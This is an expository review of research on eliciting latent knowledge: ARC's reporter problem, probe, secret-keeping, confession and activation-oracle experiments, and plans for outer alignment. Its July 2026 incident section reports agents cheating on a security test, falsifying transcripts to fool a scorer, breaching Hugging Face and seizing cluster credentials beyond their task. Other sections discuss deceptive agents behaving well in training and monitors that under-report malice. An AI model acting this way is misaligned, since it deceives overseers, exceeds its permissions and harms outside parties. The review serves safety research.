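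In practice, the evaluator who gives the rewards has limited knowledge. Friedl and colleagues show that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If people label one kind of forged clip "yes" 80% of the time, the agent does best by always answering "yes" for those clips. If the forgery fools people only 20% of the time, and the agent can't predict when, it still does best by telling the truth. This refines ARC's point about labelling errors, because random mistakes needn't favour a simulator.

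Their main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training strategy that does not favor some of the agents that perform optimally in training over others may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the answer that the evaluator will believe. The two goals earn the same rewards in training but lead to different answers outside it. This is essentially ARC's argument about the two reporters, with its assumptions made explicit.

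Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so there is no ontology mismatch and translation is trivial. This assumption makes the result more interesting, because the choice between honesty and simulation remains open even then.

Economists have methods for getting people to reveal private information. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for instance, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues explain why such methods don't solve ELK. An auction works because the auctioneer hands over the object, so bidders have a reason to be honest every time. But a model has to keep answering honestly after training, when nobody rewards its answers.

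The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that a bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It also applies only to strategies that are indifferent between equally successful agents. A strategy that favours reporters for their length, speed or the mechanism behind their answers isn't indifferent, so the theorem doesn't cover ARC's five penalties. Friedl and colleagues also suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. Their definition of indifference depends on what the developers know, because a strategy counts as indifferent if, as far as the developers can tell, training might produce either agent. If developers learned that gradient descent reliably favours honest reporters, the theorem would no longer apply to them, even if they didn't change how they train.

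## Experiments on getting models to report what they know

ARC's counterexamples and Friedl and colleagues' theorem show that training could produce a reporter that simulates people, but not that it will. A reporter trained on easy questions may keep answering honestly when the questions get harder, a possibility ARC allowed for in 2021. If this is what usually happens, developers may never need a method that works in the worst case.

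A good test has to recreate the SmartVault's problem. People, or something standing in for them, label the training cases, but they would mislabel some later cases where the model has the information to do better. The experimenters also need the right answers to those later cases, from a source not used in training. Friedl and colleagues give an example of such a source from astronomy. Astronomers had calculated Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle observed the planet through a telescope and corrected their figure by one degree.

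A reporter that is right where the labellers would be wrong is evidence for the optimistic view. If it repeats their mistakes even though someone can read the right answer from the model's internal state, that is evidence against the view. Otherwise, a wrong answer tells us little, because the model may not know the right one. No number of successes would satisfy ARC, since its standard covers models that nobody has trained yet. But if reporters kept succeeding as models got further ahead of their labellers, most developers would reasonably be reassured.

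### Early tests with probes

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" ($x^+$) and one answering "no" ($x^-$), and recorded a language model's internal state for each. They then trained a probe to turn each state into a probability $p$ that the statement is true, by minimizing

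$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The left-hand term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one, and the right-hand term penalizes probabilities near 0.5. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 gets a loss of 0.05, while one that outputs 0.5 twice gets 0.25. This method, contrast-consistent search, was on average about 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly, across six models and ten sets of questions. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led the model to answer wrongly.

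The two statements differ in more than truth. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature. When they added a random word to each question, the probe often learned to detect the word. When they wrote the opinion of a character called Alice into the prompts, it often learned to predict Alice's opinion. A probe that does this is a simple human simulator, and it arose even though nobody had rewarded it for agreeing with Alice.

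Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) got a more encouraging result in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes on prompts without Bob and tested them on prompts with Bob. They scored each probe by the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in score between prompts without Bob and prompts with Bob. For a hypothetical model that scored 0.95 without Bob and 0.45 with Bob, this probe would score about 0.90 with Bob. It recovered 75% of the gap on questions harder than those it was trained on.

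Here Bob plays the mistaken human, and the probes' outputs mostly didn't follow his errors. But the researchers trained the probes on correct labels and had taught the models both the right answers and Bob's errors. A model trained this way has to distinguish the two, which probably makes the truth easier to find.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) followed ARC's scenario more closely in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. A language model reads a text and predicts several measurements that should show whether something happened, such as whether a diamond stayed in a vault. In some cases all the measurements are positive because the outcome was good, and in others because of tampering. The task is to tell the two kinds of case apart without labelled examples of successful tampering. The researchers' techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four data sets but fell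 short of the best possible scores.

The most direct early test used a weak model in place of the human. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2. With a training method that let it confidently disagree with those labels, GPT-4 typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. It corrected many of the weak model's mistakes but still did worse than it could have with good labels.

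Training the student further on the subject matter before it saw any weak labels reliably improved the results. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, take this as evidence that a model can correct errors in its feedback when the right concept is already prominent in its internal state. That explanation also raises a concern, because models that learn from human writing become very good at predicting human mistakes, while GPT-4 had no particular reason to model GPT-2's. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues warned that this difference might make human errors easier to imitate.

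### Models trained to keep secrets

By 2025, many researchers were training models to withhold something specific and then trying to extract it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play Taboo, the game of describing a word without saying it. The word appears in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model has to infer the word from the hints it learns to give.

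The researchers recovered the word both from the model's answers alone and by using interpretability tools. These tools included the "logit lens", which shows what words the model's intermediate states would produce if the model stopped there, and sparse autoencoders, which break those states into separate features.

A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), adds two other kinds of secret. One model follows an encoded instruction in its prompt but won't reveal it. Another answers questions as if the user is a man, or in a second version a woman, but denies knowing the user's gender. The gender secret is a better test than Taboo because the model's answers usually look harmless, whereas an auditor can sometimes guess the Taboo word from the hints. One of the strongest techniques was to write the first few words of the model's reply and let it continue.

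That technique works when training has only suppressed an answer that the model would otherwise give. It would do little against a human simulator, because if you start its sentence, it will finish with another mistaken human belief.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) hid an objective, rather than a fact, in a model. They trained the model at Anthropic to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. The model had encountered some of these biases only in invented documents. Four teams then investigated it without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send it questions, did not.

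This is good evidence that access to a model's internals and training data helps an investigation. But part of the help came from training documents that described the biases in plain English, and no such documents would exist for what a model discovers on its own.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) aims to make such investigations routine by training an honest second persona to review the main model's answers. Most of its measurements come from one Anthropic model with a planted fault, and its training data consist of single exchanges in English. The persona sometimes writes an accurate review but then gives the wrong one-word verdict, "pass" or "fail", so a developer who collected only the verdicts could miss a problem that the review describes. Users can also jailbreak the persona by targeting it directly, though small changes to the text that activates it make this harder.

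Secrets that researchers plant in a model may be easier or harder to recover than those that arise naturally. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) therefore uses models whose developers trained them, for their own reasons, to avoid certain subjects. Models in the Chinese Qwen3 family often give false answers about politically sensitive events such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the facts. One remedy was to fine-tune the models on honest answers about unrelated matters. The researchers produced some of these answers by showing a language model conversations in which an assistant concealed its instructions, then asking the model to write the honest reply.

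This fine-tuning made truthful answers about the censored subjects more common, although no technique removed all the false ones. The result is one of the better ones for the optimistic view, because the models became more honest even about subjects that the training examples didn't cover. Still, the models had learned the suppressed facts from human writing and could already put them into words.

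### Learning from bad feedback

None of the models with secrets had learned to say what a mistaken labeller would say, which is the failure ARC fears. To test for that, researchers have to train models on incorrect labels or rewards.

Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, compared human labels with labels that a model produced for itself. Their algorithm searches for a set of answers that don't contradict each other and are each easy for the model to predict from the rest. Models fine-tuned on these answers did as well as models fine-tuned on correct ones at checking maths solutions and on a test built around common misconceptions.

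The result closest to ARC's problem came from judging an author's gender from their writing, a task that everybody understands but hardly anybody can do reliably. People were right about 60% of the time. A model trained on its own coherent answers reached about 80%, as good as one trained on correct answers, whereas training it on human labels would have made it worse.

When the researchers arbitrarily decided that poems mentioning the sun were better, the method did no better than chance at picking up that preference, because the model had no existing concept to match. The method finds whatever coherent idea is most prominent. On most questions that idea seems to be the truth, but "what people would say" is also a coherent idea, and Alice's opinion was prominent enough that a probe tracked it instead of the truth.

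Harris and colleagues keep the bad feedback but tell the model how bad it is by describing the evaluator in every training prompt. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any the model has seen, hoping the model will extrapolate.

In their first experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political answers labelled with one of four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then tested the model with the new label "UNBIASED" on 1,350 pairs of prompts that approached the same topic from opposite sides. Another language model graded the results.

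The other experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge sums. When a user claims, for example, that 3 + 4 = 8, the model earns 1 point for rejecting the claim and $s$ points for accepting it, where $s$ varies between 0.5 and 1.5 and represents how suggestible the evaluator is. The label in the prompt states the evaluator's suggestibility. After training, the label describes an evaluator with a suggestibility of zero.

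| Measure | Original model | Bad feedback, no label | Bad feedback, shuffled labels | Bad feedback, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed political answers | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |
| Wrong sums accepted | 47.4% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% |
| Accuracy on sums | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |

Shuffled labels didn't help, so the benefit comes from what the labels mean and not just from extra text in the prompt. The political result is modest. Biased training lowered the model's even-handedness score by 32 points, and correct labels restored 15 of them. The original model still scored much higher, although it refused to answer more often. The grader came from the same family as the model that wrote the training answers, and Harris and colleagues treat the scores as only a rough guide.

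The average for sums is misleading because the nine training runs had two very different outcomes. In six, the model learned to follow the labels, and in the other three it stayed about as agreeable as the original model. A developer with an answer key can discard the three failures, but the SmartVault's owner has no such key for thefts that nobody can detect.

The rewards also make this problem easier than ARC's. If $s$ is spread evenly over its range, accepting a wrong sum earns 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it, so training doesn't push a model without labels to change. A model with labels can detect when $s$ is below 1, and in all those cases training already rewards it for contradicting the user. It then has to extend that behaviour to an even less suggestible evaluator. In the SmartVault, training never rewards the reporter for exposing a theft that people can't see, so the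 reporter has no such behaviour to extend.

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., 2025) describes a different approach, in which OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a separate account of whether it obeyed its instructions. The reward for this confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model loses no reward for its answer by admitting a violation. OpenAI tested the model in situations that included hallucination, scheming and cheating on tasks. On average, it broke its instructions and then failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases, though training improved its honesty only modestly.

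Separating the two rewards is an advance because it removes one reason to hide misconduct, but something still has to judge whether a confession is honest. If the judge mistakenly believes that the diamond is safe, it will reward a confession that reports no problem. The researchers say they assume that admitting misbehaviour is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. This assumption is most plausible for misbehaviour that the judge can recognize.

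### Reporters that read another model's internal state

Activation oracles are the systems that most resemble ARC's reporter. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a copy of a language model to answer questions about the original model's activations, the lists of numbers that make up its internal state. They record activations while the original model reads a text, then insert them at placeholder positions in the oracle's prompt, next to an ordinary question that the oracle answers in ordinary language.

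The researchers train the oracle on questions whose answers they can check. It classifies texts, answers questions about a model's instructions, and predicts the words before or after the point where they took the activations. They then test it on information that isn't in the text, such as something the original model learned in fine-tuning. On four such tests, the best oracles matched or beat earlier methods of examining a model's internals, and on three of the four they beat every other method, including those that only question the model.

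So a reporter trained on easy questions answered a harder kind, which is the generalization optimists hope for. However, an oracle can also succeed by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering as anyone who had read it would. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) say in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that this "text inversion" makes oracles hard to evaluate. Text inversion is also very close to human simulation. An oracle that relies on it will be right whenever the text reveals the answer, but will fail when the model has worked out something a reader wouldn't notice.

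Bauer and colleagues also tried to reduce two common faults, invented answers and vague ones. They trained the oracle on text that the model had written, improved the conversational data, fed activations from more layers into the oracle, and changed the formula for inserting them. The resulting oracle was much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. They released AObench, a set of tests for comparing oracles.

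Another way to reduce invented answers is to ask an oracle the same question several times and keep only the answers that most of its attempts agree on. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language* (2026) describes this method and also finds that some oracles state more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Checking for agreement is a sensible way to filter out random mistakes, but it wouldn't catch a human simulator, which would give the same wrong answer every time.

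An oracle can also stop reporting a specific concept. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies fine-tuned oracles with such blind spots, and distinguishes between a concept being present in the activations and the oracle being able to put it into words. People will trust an oracle that answers most questions well, but good answers about other subjects are no evidence that it would mention the one it has learned to ignore.

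### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents tried to falsify evidence about their own work, although no researcher had planted the behaviour. They were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which they had to exploit a specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of text, the "flag", as proof. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated began exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

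The agents had already found a way to produce correct flags by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the flags. The transcript was their equivalent of the SmartVault's camera, and many of them looked for ways to make it show a legitimate success. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find information about how the scorer worked.

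The agents discussed all of this openly in their written reasoning. One proposed creating a log with a "sanitized fake trajectory". In at least 20% of the runs METR examined, agents showed a clear interest in altering transcripts. Whenever they explained why, they said they wanted to fool the scorer and did not mention fooling people. About 7% of the transcripts contain entries that agents falsified to show a different action from the one that took place. All the falsified entries METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones.

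Agents also wrote that they were exceeding their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and continued because of its goal. Others refused to take part and wrote that the attack was unethical.

The agents put a lot of work into falsifying the record of their actions but barely tried to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript would have seen that too. METR isn't sure why, but one of its guesses is that OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning, so the models may never have learned that anybody checks it.

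Nobody was checking the agents' written reasoning that week. OpenAI had systems to monitor it but wasn't running them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It made this judgement in hindsight, after using the incident to improve its monitoring, but the quotations make the claim easy to believe.

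In its technical report, OpenAI also describes how agents took control of one of its research clusters on July 19 and obtained credentials for several other internal services. METR's investigation covers events only up to July 13, so its findings about the agents' reasoning don't extend to this episode.

The incident supports the optimistic view in one important respect, because powerful models tampered with evidence on their own initiative and the information people needed was still written in language they could read. But the knowledge was hardly latent, since the agents planned in words and nobody had to translate their plans from an internal state. We can learn little from it about models that do more of their thinking without words, or whose training has rewarded them for making their reasoning look good.

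Even an honest report from the agents would have contained a serious error, because the transcript check they were trying to defeat didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test. That version checked only for the correct flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository under an innocent-sounding description. The copy of Sol that summarized this case didn't make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. A second copy, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern.

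METR saw no sign that either copy was misleading it on purpose, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Changing the instructions reduced some of these problems, but METR found that the copies of Sol were often unreliable and that some of their errors went unnoticed for some time. METR still had to rely heavily on their reports because the evidence was so hard to check by hand.

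### Knowledge that has no human name

Several of these experiments set a truthful answer against the answer a mistaken person would give, with mixed results. The truthful answer mostly prevailed over Bob's errors, and GPT-4 corrected many of its weak teacher's labels. But probes followed Alice's opinion, and in a third of the runs on sums, the final model still agreed with the user. Which answer prevails seems to depend on which is more prominent in the model and on small details of training. That is better than ARC's worst case, but a poor basis for trusting a system when nobody knows the right answers.

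None of the experiments involves a real ontology mismatch. The hidden facts are a secret word, a user's gender, a wrong sum, a banned topic or a plan to cheat, and a person could state any of them in a few words. The models also learned from human writing, which uses all of these concepts. Even in the experiment on authors, where the model picked up clues that people miss, it had to answer with an everyday human category.

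Scale is another limitation. Harris and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the agents in the July incident. As models improve, reporters could shift toward the truth or toward human opinion, because better models know more that is true and also predict people better.

An experiment on mismatch would need a model that didn't get its concepts from people. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that navigates with a camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The operator receives the same lidar readings as the drone but can't interpret them, so the drone may estimate the size and shape of nearby objects much better than the operator can. Researchers could train a network on such readings alone, have people label the objects from misleading camera views, and train a reporter on those labels. They could then measure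 the objects with a tape measure and check whether the reporter's answers matched the measurements or the labels.

Researchers could also repeat the experiment with networks whose internal concepts are increasingly different from human ones. ARC's Game of Life example suggests that a large enough mismatch would favour the human simulator. If reporters stayed honest across the whole range, ARC's argument would look much less relevant to real systems. If they started reporting what humans believe at some point, researchers would have a first estimate of how large a mismatch it takes.

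## What a truthful reporter would and would not solve

A solution to ELK would let people train reporters that truthfully report what their predictors know. The SmartVault's owner could then reject every plan that the predictor knows involves tampering. ARC had the much larger hope that a truthful reporter would also help complete outer alignment. The plan for this uses the cake-baking AI that Christiano and colleagues call Cakey.

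### Taking the skills without the baker

Cakey's developers score each cake from 1 to 10, so after its coup Cakey makes sure that every cake gets a 10. ARC's plan for getting Cakey's skills without training Cakey has four steps:

1. Search for instructions that would let a human with AI helpers bake cakes as good as Cakey's. This is imitative generalization, and amplification helps the human to use instructions that may be enormous.
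2. Translate the parts of the instructions that nobody can read. The most useful instruction might be to run a certain physics simulation, which predicts cakes superbly but doesn't mention people or whether they are alive. A solution to ELK would find what in the simulation corresponds to those concepts.
3. Have the assisted human score predicted futures by whether people are safe and keep their options open.
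4. Train a reward model to imitate the scores, and use it to train a new AI.

The search comes first because the person who scores a future has to foresee its consequences as well as the AI could. The assisted human can't lower the score for a way to seize power that Cakey would have discovered but the instructions leave out. The reward model is used because a human with many helpers would be far too slow to score every plan during training.

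The table shows what the translation adds, using invented scores out of 10.

| Predicted future | Cakey's reward | Score from the footage alone | Score with a truthful reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good cakes, ordinary life | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Open coup, forced tens | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Coup hidden behind faked footage of ordinary life | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Either coup would satisfy an AI that maximizes Cakey's reward. If people score only the footage, training favours the hidden coup, because faked footage can look slightly better than real life. With a truthful reporter, training favours the ordinary future instead.

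The procedure does not depend on the cake example, and Christiano and colleagues think it could replace any reward based on consequences. They also acknowledge many possible problems with every step. For example, the search has to find knowledge as efficiently as ordinary training does, and a truthful reporter does not make the search more efficient.

### Leaving the hard questions to later selves

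Scoring a future seems to require knowing what is good. An AI's plans might affect the world for centuries and involve forms of life whose moral importance nobody today could judge, and narrow elicitation can't help with such judgments.

ARC's proposal is to ask people only whom they would trust to decide next. Suppose that the AI is considering whether to lock someone's door tonight. In one predicted future the person gets dinner, and in the other they miss a meal. The person doesn't need a theory of the good to prefer tomorrow's well-fed self as a decision-maker. That later self then chooses whom to trust for the following day, and so on. If $S$ is the set of people who appear in all the futures the AI is considering, and $U_H(H')$ is how much person $H$ would like to hand over to person $H'$, the chain in a simple deterministic world is

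$$H_{t+1} = \arg\max_{H' \in S} U_{H_t}(H').$$

The chain starts with today's person, $H_0$. After many rounds, the AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best. People can also delegate to somebody else, or to a machine, if they expect wiser decisions that way.

No AI could predict in detail what people at the far end of such a chain will think. Christiano and colleagues reply that it only needs to work out that they won't want to be dead or powerless, so it should keep people safe, gather resources on their behalf and wait for instructions. An unaligned AI that seeks power also has to reason about resources that its future copies will use, so ARC hopes that the aligned AI can reuse much of that reasoning. This plan assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy is easy compared with everything else the AI is doing, and that waiting for people to make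 up their minds isn't a disaster.

Small mistakes could also add up. If each day's choice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending the chain permanently astray, the chance of this happening within ten years would be about 31%. ARC accepts this risk because people already face it, as their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow.

For the chain to work, the reporter has to establish that the people in a predicted future are as they appear. They might instead be moving pictures, automata, actors trained to look happy, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to distinguish all of these from the ordinary case, where people look well because they are well. The reporter doesn't have to explain what happened in the other cases.

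If an AI assembles a strawberry atom by atom, people may never agree on whether it is really a strawberry. But they can ask a truthful reporter questions with clear answers, such as whether somebody picked it from a plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of another, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange.

A truthful reporter might not reveal some abnormal causes of what people say and do. Suppose Bob says that the capital of France is Paris because a machine in his head has replaced the part of his brain that stores such facts. A reporter that says Bob learned the answer in school is plainly wrong. But suppose someone asks Bob for a random number and tiny machines nudge him towards 7. People have no explanation for such choices except chance, so ARC would accept "chance" as the answer. A clever manipulator could work entirely through things that people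 regard as chance.

### Manipulation that looks like chance

Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make paperclips. Five years later, someone who watched it decides that paperclips are wonderful. This person is well fed and unharmed, and every step in their thinking looks normal. A narrow reporter would have nothing to report, even though the advertisement has led the person's later selves to favor paperclips.

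ARC's idea relies on the fact that manipulation has to be carefully chosen. Before watching, the person doesn't care which of many similar advertisements they see. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and the person would rate a paperclip future 10 out of 10 after watching the one the marketer chose, but 1 after any of the others. An AI that uses the average rating, about 1.01, has almost no reason to pursue paperclips, even though nobody has detected the manipulation.

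Averaging can also go wrong without a manipulator. People might slowly lose their judgement in any atmosphere slightly different from Earth's, too gradually for an observer to notice. If the AI averages over 1,000 possible atmospheres and people stay sane in only ten, the average mostly reflects people who have lost their judgement. ARC would therefore let the AI depart from the average when one situation is much closer to the conditions humans are adapted to.

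The AI may find it easier to make people in the future feel satisfied than to serve them well. ARC would have people in one possible future judge a different one, so that manipulating the people in a future can't raise that future's score. These judges would question the AI about the future they are judging, as the SmartVault's owner questions it about a plan.

All of this requires answers to counterfactual questions. To average over advertisements, the AI has to say what would have happened if the marketer had chosen differently. Such questions are fairly easy to answer about the AI's own options, which it compares anyway, but much harder about an opponent's options, which it may be unable to list. Christiano and colleagues hope that whatever rough reasoning lets the AI predict its opponent will also answer these questions, but they think it fairly plausible that counterfactuals will remain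 an open problem even after narrow ELK is solved. Elsewhere they list as an advantage of ELK that researchers can start work on it without first specifying counterfactuals. This may only postpone that work, because the plan that makes narrow answers sufficient seems to depend on counterfactuals.

### A good reward and a bad student

Even a perfect reward would not solve inner alignment, because an AI with the goal of gaining power might behave well in training to stop developers from changing or discarding it.

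Christiano and colleagues hope that work on ELK would help here because they think the deceptive and honest AIs resemble the two reporters. In each pair, both candidates do equally well in training, so developers need a penalty that favours the honest one. The researchers also return to the original purpose of imitative generalization, which was to avoid creating a deceptive agent at all.

The comparison is partly fair, but a penalty that works on reporters may not work on agents. For example, the human simulator depends on the finished video, but a deceptive agent might have no similar dependence that a penalty could target. Such an agent could also recognize that it is in training and adapt to the test, whereas the simplest human simulator answers every question as a person would.

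A truthful reporter attached to the new AI would still be valuable because people could ask it whether a proposed plan ends with humans losing control, and a deceptive agent that had already worked out the answer could no longer hide it. But ELK is about facts in the outside world, and ARC deliberately avoids questions about what an AI is "trying" to do. If the agent hasn't yet considered what it will do when an opportunity arises, the reporter may have no prediction of a coup to report. ARC later proposed another remedy for deception, mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags inputs where a model produces its usual output for an unusual internal reason.

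### Predictors that do their own learning

So far the predictor has been a fixed model of the world. A more capable one might train models of its own. Suppose the vault's predictor detects an unfamiliar machine in the room and quickly trains a small network to simulate it. That network may contain information about the machine that is stored nowhere else in the predictor. Because the predictor trains a new network for each episode, no fixed translation will work for all of them.

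The reporter would need to solve a small ELK problem every time. It could use ARC's solution, whatever that turns out to be, to find an honest inner reporter. Or it could use ordinary gradient descent to find an inner reporter that answers as a human would. Both methods get the same training score, and the dishonest one is simpler. Christiano and colleagues point out that alignment researchers are going to great trouble to avoid the dishonest method, but training only for low loss gives a model no incentive to avoid it.

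A related case is a predictor that plans its own thinking. It might have something like scratch paper and use an inner model to choose which calculations would lead to a good forecast. Both the inner model and any program the predictor runs on the scratch paper can then have latent knowledge, so one ELK problem becomes two smaller ones.

ARC considers three responses. Developers could use imitative generalization to find the inner learner and show it to people, who would apply ELK to it directly. They could ask the model for a certificate, evidence that its answer came from a sound procedure. For instance, if the fastest reporter is always honest, the certificate might show that the inner reporter is the fastest one. Or they could do nothing and hope that a good solution carries over to the inner learner. ARC has little confidence in that, because a capable model may recognize questions that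 could never have appeared in training and answer them differently.

The extra computation ELK requires may not be a serious obstacle. If ELK adds 10% to the computation used for learning at every level, and each level spends a fifth of its computation on learning at the level below, the total addition is 10% + 2% + 0.4% and so on, or 12.5%. The harder problem is making training prefer the honest procedure inside the model. Christiano and colleagues thought this might be straightforward once they had solved the simpler case, or might contain most of the difficulty. If someone had given them a powerful AI in 2021, they would have expected their best methods to fail on large enough models of this kind.

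### Whether the plan has a first step

Several parts of ARC's plan depend on one another:

| Task | What it relies on | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Using debate to judge predicted futures | ELK | Debaters support their predictions by questioning the AI's model of the world |
| Keeping mistakes out of ELK's training labels | Debate or amplification | An untrustworthy critic could talk labellers out of correct answers |
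| ELK for models that learn or plan | Imitative generalization, and ELK again | People have to find the inner model and then question it |
| Imitative generalization | ELK | The best model of the world may contain no human concepts |

ELK depends on debate, and debate, in ARC's phrase, "bottoms out" in ELK. At first glance this looks circular, as if neither could be built first.

However, debate has two different jobs here. Debaters need a truthful reporter to judge a predicted future, because that takes facts no human could check. To clean the training labels, they only have to find mistakes in episodes chosen because people can follow them, which doesn't require solving ELK for hard cases. For example, if a labeller says the diamond is safe and an AI critic points out a gap in the footage, the labeller can look at the gap and withdraw the label.

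Developers would still need very clean labels. With a billion labels, they might need an error rate below one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues propose to penalize an answer only when people are confident that another is better, so that doubtful labels do no harm. If a few wrong labels determine whether training produces an honest reporter or a human simulator, developers may also be able to detect those labels by their unusual influence on training and recheck them. A reporter that learns from 10,000 examples instead of a billion would tolerate a much higher error rate. The critics also have to be trustworthy, because a sufficiently clever one might be able to make people doubt anything. ARC proposes to build up gradually, with AI systems that people have already aligned helping to supervise slightly more capable ones. This process can start with critics weak enough for people to check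 unaided.

ELK for models that learn works in the other direction, from large models to the smaller ones inside them. This is an argument by induction, which is sound if the simplest case has a solution and a solution for small models can always be extended to the larger models that contain them. ARC's simplest case is ontology identification, where only the translation is missing. The row for imitative generalization therefore isn't circular either, if someone can solve this case directly.

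Nobody had done so in 2021, and the simplest case may be harder than it looks. Christiano and colleagues suggest in a footnote that their methods might already be close to solving ontology identification, and that most of the remaining difficulty comes from reporters that themselves optimize. One example is the reporter that searches for shortcuts and stops early when it can predict what people will believe. If that is right, researchers can't solve the simplest case without handling some optimization, which was supposed to come later. ARC distrusts research that assumes half of the problem is solved in order to study the other half.

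ARC also considers building the reporter up during training, by starting with a good reporter for the current predictor and asking how to find a good one after one more step of gradient descent. An untrained network seems a safe starting point because it knows almost nothing. But Christiano has mentioned, as an extreme possibility, that a large enough network could be dangerous before any training, if patterns of activity inside it competed and the most successful took over. This is unlikely, but a worst-case argument has to account for it.

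The plan is therefore an induction, and any circularity in it does not make it impossible, but ARC had no proven starting point and no proven way to take each further step. A developer who only wants a method for realistic models is in a better position, because a reporter that works on most of today's networks would be a usable starting point.

### Soares on knowledge that training never touched

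In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares (2022) argues that most research avoids the central difficulty. He expects a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems become much more capable across many fields at once but the properties that kept them aligned fail to carry over. He addresses his discussion of ELK to an imagined version of Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher.

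Soares's first objection is that the new abilities may not come from gradient descent. Humans gained most of their technology through culture, while their genes hardly changed. If an AI improves in a similar way, developers may have no training step at which to correct it. Soares also expects the AI's concepts to become unreadable to the reporter. He compares this to scanning the brains of mammals throughout evolution. A researcher might decode the visual system very well and still be unprepared for one species becoming far more intelligent. To keep up, the reporter would have to make sense of an alien mind, and Soares suspects people will get that ability only from systems that have already become far more capable.

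Christiano replied that ARC already studies gains of this kind. An AI might search for better ideas internally, let successful habits of thought spread, deliberately choose how to think, or design new algorithms. He considered internal search part of the problem of models that do their own learning. He argued that an AI that is aligned before it deliberately changes how it thinks should want to stay aligned, and would treat a risky new algorithm as a problem to solve, much as people do. He also rejected the idea that the reporter is a separate AI decoding an unfamiliar mind, since ARC would update it with the predictor at every step. Above all, he wanted a specific example of a computation that would defeat the reporter, and thought Soares's argument was too vague to provide one.

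The real disagreement is about this demand for examples. If the hardest part of alignment is finding a concrete description of what goes wrong, a method that works only on concrete failures will keep missing that part. Christiano answered that a deep problem should show up in particular cases, and that existing proposals fail for much more basic reasons. He seems right that saying "the reporter may stop working" doesn't yet explain why it would. But ARC's appendix leaves the case closest to Soares's worry unsolved, so ARC has made room for the objection in its plan without answering it.

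The agents in the July 2026 incident are a mild example of knowledge that grows outside training. They pooled what they had learned by exchanging messages, without any gradient step adding it to their weights, although people could at least read the messages.

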